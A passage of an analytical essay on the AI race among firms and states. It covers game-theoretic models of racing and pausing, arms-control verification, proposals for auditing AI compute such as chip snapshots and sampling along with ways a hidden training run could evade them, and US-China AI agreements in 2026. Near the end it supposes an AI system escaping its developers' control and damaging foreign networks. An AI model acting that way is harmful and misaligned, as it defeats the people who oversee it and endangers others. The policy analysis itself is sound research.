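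The executives were right that rivals were close. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring, but had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google had opened its chatbot, LaMDA, only to limited testing. Like the states that struck first in 1950 and 1967, the executives had better reason to fear their rivals' capabilities than their rivals' immediate plans.

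More recent launches look different because firms were reacting to products they could see. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that competition can change a launch date, but because DeepSeek's model was already public, it doesn't show that uncertainty about rivals has the same effect.

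The motive is less clear for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about three weeks after Google's Gemini 3. Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought the launch forward. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the model had been in development for months and the code red was not why it came out that week. Both accounts could be partly true, since a firm can work on a model for months and still bring its launch forward by a week or two.

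Evidence that firms cut safety work to launch sooner is more indirect. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had reduced the time for testing some models from months to days, and people familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Tan points to OpenAI's closure in May 2024 of a team that worked on controlling future AI, after the team's leaders resigned. Safety researchers who left complained that commercial timetables were taking priority. Tan infers that firms were afraid of losing a decisive race, but a company might also neglect safety to earn money sooner.

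Frequent releases alone are weak evidence that AI developers fear each other, because firms whose models are improving quickly will also release often.

### Launches that firms delayed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and improvement. During those months it hurried out ChatGPT, a weaker system, while holding back GPT-4. One explanation is that ChatGPT gave OpenAI a product that could compete, which reduced the pressure to release GPT-4.

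In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the model back once it was public. OpenAI released it the following month. This short delay shows that a firm in a competitive market can still wait when a mistake would be hard to reverse. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of coming second always outweighs the harm of a disaster, although the prize for being first with that model was also much smaller than in Tan's race.

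Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is a stronger case, because the company gave up a chance to be first. It later said it had tried to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had helped narrow that gap, so OpenAI's fear of being second had weakened Anthropic's reason for holding back.

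### When the best models are out of sight

A firm can delay a launch and keep building better models in private. Delaying launches therefore does not necessarily slow a race, and a firm's released products may not show rivals how far it has got. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how this gap between released and private models affects two firms that might agree, without a contract, to develop AI no faster than safety research allows.

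In one model of competing AI firms, disaster is possible only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back. If it is high enough, they can keep holding back but cannot race forever. Restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model assumes that hidden systems pose no danger until they are released. In practice, someone could steal such a system or lose control of it before then.

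Hopenhayn and Squintani found that secrecy makes firms wait longer, while here it makes them more likely to race. The first result is about when to launch a product, and the second is about how fast to develop it. A firm may be less afraid of an imminent launch if it can't see a rival's finished product, but it also has less reason to believe the rival has slowed down if it can't see the rival's research. Secrecy could therefore delay launches while speeding up development.

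*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Suppose the next step would raise a firm's profits by 3% but carry a 5% risk of ending both businesses. Each firm would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

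In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

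If they meant it, they are in a stag hunt, and they keep racing partly because they are unsure about their rivals. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same statements, because it would also like its rivals to slow down. Critics of the proposal suspect another motive and warn that government limits could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Actions that put a firm at a disadvantage are better evidence. Anthropic took such an action in 2022 by keeping Claude private, but only until other companies' products had nearly caught up.

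## Can readiness be verified, and does verification reduce the fear?

Checking that a rival has really stopped is a problem that governments have long faced when trying to limit weapons, and that AI companies would face in a pause. An inspector who can confirm that a country is not preparing to attack will often also learn where its forces are, how they work and how to destroy them. The country therefore has a reason to keep the inspector out even if it plans no attack, and its rival can't tell from the refusal whether it is planning one.

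### The price of letting inspectors in

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because the openness needed to catch cheating can also make a country easier to attack. Arms races waste money, since two rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else. But each would need to see enough of the other's forces to catch cheating. If that takes more openness than a country can safely allow, no agreement will work, even between two governments that would both have honoured it.

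Suppose a country has hidden 100 mobile missile launchers, and a rival that attacked without knowing where they were would destroy 30. Inspectors free to search the whole country could confirm that there were only 100. But if they also reported the locations, an attack the next morning might destroy 90. The country would have 10 surviving launchers instead of 70, and it might well prefer to keep paying for an arms race. Mobile launchers, unlike missiles in fixed silos, can move after an inspection. The country could accept the inspection if they did, because the count would still be right once the locations were out of date.

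Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of all arming by states in the past two centuries. In Iraq, American intelligence agencies used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces in December 1998. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons left to hide. Three cases can't show that the trade-off is the main obstacle everywhere, since governments also arm for prestige or to please their generals.

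Rivals can accept verification more easily when it reveals little that would help an attacker. In 1955, the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that the two superpowers let each other take aerial photographs of their territory. By 1972, when they signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles, satellites were already photographing both countries, so the agreement exposed little that was still secret. Many of the missiles were also in hardened silos or on submarines, so an enemy who knew the total still could not destroy them all. A later treaty, New START, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

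Exposure can still hurt the weaker side. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, which calmed Washington. That October, Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, where they could partly close the gap.

### What an inspector can establish

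Schelling addressed this question in "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), soon after an East-West conference on surprise attack in Geneva ended without agreement. He pointed out that measures against surprise attack protect weapons rather than people, because their purpose is to preserve each side's secure second strike. Inspectors therefore need to find only enough hidden missiles to keep a first strike from working.

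Schelling therefore concluded that a high limit on missiles is safer than a low one. Suppose each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and a country would dare to strike if it expected its victim to have only five missiles left. If the limit is 20 missiles each, a country that cheats needs 40, so it has to hide 20. If the limit is 160 each, it needs 800 and has to hide 640. Inspectors might easily miss 20 missiles in a large country, but only very incompetent inspectors would miss 640. Complete disarmament would require the best inspection of all, because a few hidden weapons could be decisive.

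Some of what inspectors learn also goes out of date quickly. A count of missile silos stays accurate for months because silos take a long time to build, but a report that bomber crews are off duty is accurate only until someone calls them back. Inspection can give almost no warning of an attack by missiles that are always ready to launch within minutes.

Schelling also considered a government that needs to prove during a crisis that it is not planning to attack. It can show an inspector 50 bombers standing empty on a runway, but it can't show him that there isn't a 51st somewhere else. The best it can do is show that forces it would certainly need for an attack are not preparing for one. This is convincing only if the rival already knows roughly what those forces are.

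### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the country. Nuclear technology is ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the work happens in a few specialized buildings, and inspecting them reveals little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

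AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is widespread. Software that plans deliveries for a supermarket could plan them for an army, and it may run on computers that hold other business or military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and it is why they reject proposals for an international agency that would inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material. To check a general-purpose model, inspectors would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it.

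They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A crewless cargo ship with hidden missile launchers would look like any other. Commercial drones became weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI might cut the time for such conversions from months to hours.

But policy can make military and civilian technology diverge. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, military planners had put the missiles in hardened silos to survive an attack, while civilian space agencies kept their rockets above ground and built them to carry heavy loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody did it to help inspectors.

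Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and AI companies to create such differences on purpose. They propose a cartel whose members would put cryptographic watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct chips or isolated networks, and design it so that an auditor could follow its decisions. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention for that reason, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

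A watermark identifies only the systems of states that follow the rules. A state hiding a military system would leave the watermark off, so auditors would have to search supposedly civilian systems, which is the intrusive inspection that the cartel is supposed to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe also state demanding conditions. Any secret advantage from cheating must be small and short-lived, and the first country to build AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. Governments that believed these conditions held would have little reason to fear a first strike. The cartel might therefore keep a fairly calm rivalry from getting worse, but it offers much less to two governments that each think the other is about to win for good.

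### What outsiders could check in 2026

The physical side of AI development is much easier to observe than the intellectual side. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the best ones. A cluster of 100,000 can draw about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and looking for telltale patterns of energy use, none of which would require a developer to show anyone its code.

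But counting chips is becoming harder. China can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but has ordered few while it builds up its own chip industry, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As China makes more chips itself, foreign sales records will reveal less about its computing power. Inspectors who counted only the chips in China would also miss the advanced chips that Chinese organisations can rent in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November.

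A data centre may be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and inspectors cannot tell which from the location of its chips. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they are training. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its work. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss the run if the country kept that 1% off its books.

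Mauricio Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control in 2023 and thought that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. The preparation includes inventing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and building a partial inspection system that governments could quickly expand. No international body yet inspects AI training in this way.

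Better algorithms weaken any limit based on hardware. If they cut the computing needed for a given system to a third each year, a job that took 100,000 chips would take about 11,000 two years later. Algorithms are also hard to monitor, because satellites can't see them and a researcher can memorize one and take it abroad.

Developers can hide finished models too. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* mentions Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic withheld from the public to stop hackers from exploiting it. The public knew about Mythos because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A government with a secret project would have good reason not to, and even inspectors with full access to its models could not tell from them what the government meant to do.

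A complete list of a country's data centres and power supplies, made for verification, would also be a list of targets for any rival that adopted MAIM, the proposal to sabotage bids for sole control of superintelligence. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is especially awkward here because a data centre, unlike a mobile missile launcher, can't be moved after an inspection.

### When better information makes things worse

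Kreps fears a long period of ambiguity before AGI, which she compares to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer AGI to arrive quickly and in fairly open view, with governments able to see test results and how much computing power each project uses. She also hopes AGI could prevent misunderstandings by predicting how a rival would interpret a military move.

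The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information, because the superpowers' retaliatory forces also became more secure after 1962. Haste is also dangerous in itself, and in the same collection the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps also admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage, which makes transparency a prisoner's dilemma.

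Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race and possibly cause trouble near the end. A developer that sees that its rival is far from a working AGI can take time to make its own system safe. But a developer that is behind and sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system, because it expects to lose everything if it waits.

Tan argues this without deriving it from the model, but the model's payoffs can illustrate it. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 60, a catastrophe is worth -100 to each side, and deploying subtracts 10. The leader's system has a 50% chance of being safe, and whoever deploys first ends the race. If nobody deploys, both sides get 0. Deploying immediately is better for the laggard than waiting only if its own system is likely enough to be safe, and the table shows the probability required.

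| Chance that the leader is about to deploy | Winner takes everything | Second place gets 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 77% |
| 50% | 53% | 63% |
| 100% | 38% | 49% |

Suppose the winner takes everything and the laggard, which can't see the leader, puts the chance that the leader is about to deploy at 50%. Without monitoring, the laggard will deploy if its system has a 60% chance of being safe and wait if that chance is 45%. With perfect monitoring, it will deploy in either case only when it sees that the leader is about to, which is half the time. Monitoring therefore helps when a side would otherwise have deployed out of fear, but does harm when uncertainty would have kept it waiting.

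Kreps and Tan could both be right, because Kreps worries about governments that act on a bad guess and Tan worries about a laggard that learns the truth. Which danger is greater depends on what each side would do if it stayed ignorant.

Tan proposes combining monitoring with sharing the prize. In the table, guaranteeing 30% to whoever comes second makes the laggard insist on a safer system, whatever it believes about the leader. Tan's proposed deposits also depend on monitoring, because someone must be able to check that a system is certified.

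### Reassurance that needs less proof

Rivals would have less need to know who was ahead if they were less afraid of what the winner would do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

One approach is to make promises that the country would suffer for breaking, such as a public commitment that puts its reputation at stake. Another is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival. The measures they discuss include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, limiting some capabilities through hardware, and changing how the government controls its own use of AI.

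A government's promise is convincing only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gains from dominating the world could be enormous. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had won. Even a sincere government may be replaced by a less scrupulous one, or its members may grow more ambitious as they gain power. Jervis pointed out that governments cannot bind their successors, which is much more troubling if a successor might inherit superintelligence.

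Patell and Guest think complete reassurance would probably be impossible if rivals were certain that the United States would gain this power and that it wanted to use it against them. But uncertain rivals need less reassurance. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give one country such power, a 50% chance that the United States would be that country, and a 60% chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 15%. If the rival would launch a preventive attack whenever the danger exceeded 10%, it would attack. Lowering the 60% estimate to 35% would reduce the danger to about 9%, and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain that AI could give one country such power and that the United States would get it, that estimate would have to fall below 10%.

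Some of these measures would still need verification. Foreign governments can read a published specification, but they can't tell whether the military's copy of the model follows it. They may also distrust what private companies do. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the capabilities of Google-owned DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

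Patell and Guest argue that by reassuring its enemies, the United States would be protecting itself from a terrible war, though critics may object that reassurance is a concession. They add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy requires even less knowledge of a rival. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It would not need to win the race, slow it down or know exactly who was ahead. The strategy draws on the Cold War idea of secure second-strike forces.

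In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's terms, resilience raises S, the payoff to a side that waits and is attacked. Suppose two equal rivals value peace at 10, with F = 8, W = 5 and S = 0. Peace is impossible under strategic risk because it would need to be worth more than 13. If both became resilient enough to raise S to 4, that threshold would fall to 9, and they could keep the peace without learning anything new about each other.

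This strategy works only if resilience does not also raise F, as a missile shield can. It would also fail if AI produced a weapon that nobody could counter, and planners have to choose their defences before they know what they will face.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The measures the American and Chinese governments have announced so far involve little verification. According to The Standard, Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, and the two countries then cooperated little until Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI in May 2026.

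The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Hindustan Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

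An incident channel could help prevent the kind of escalation in Schelling's warning-system model. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and damaged foreign networks, a quick explanation might keep the other government from mistaking the accident for an attack. But a government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation, so the channel would work better if the two sides could also exchange evidence.

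On 10 November, Bessent said the governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could be useful because governments that test AI the same way are less likely to disagree about who is ahead, and a testing method reveals much less than a model does. But neither side would learn about models that the other kept secret.

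Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The leaders did not put this in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult even for inspectors on site, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it is still technically involved. Both governments may keep the promise anyway, since neither has much to gain from letting its own AI start a war.

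None of these measures would show either government how close the other is to AGI. The two sides chose 27 November for their next AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's UDN. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
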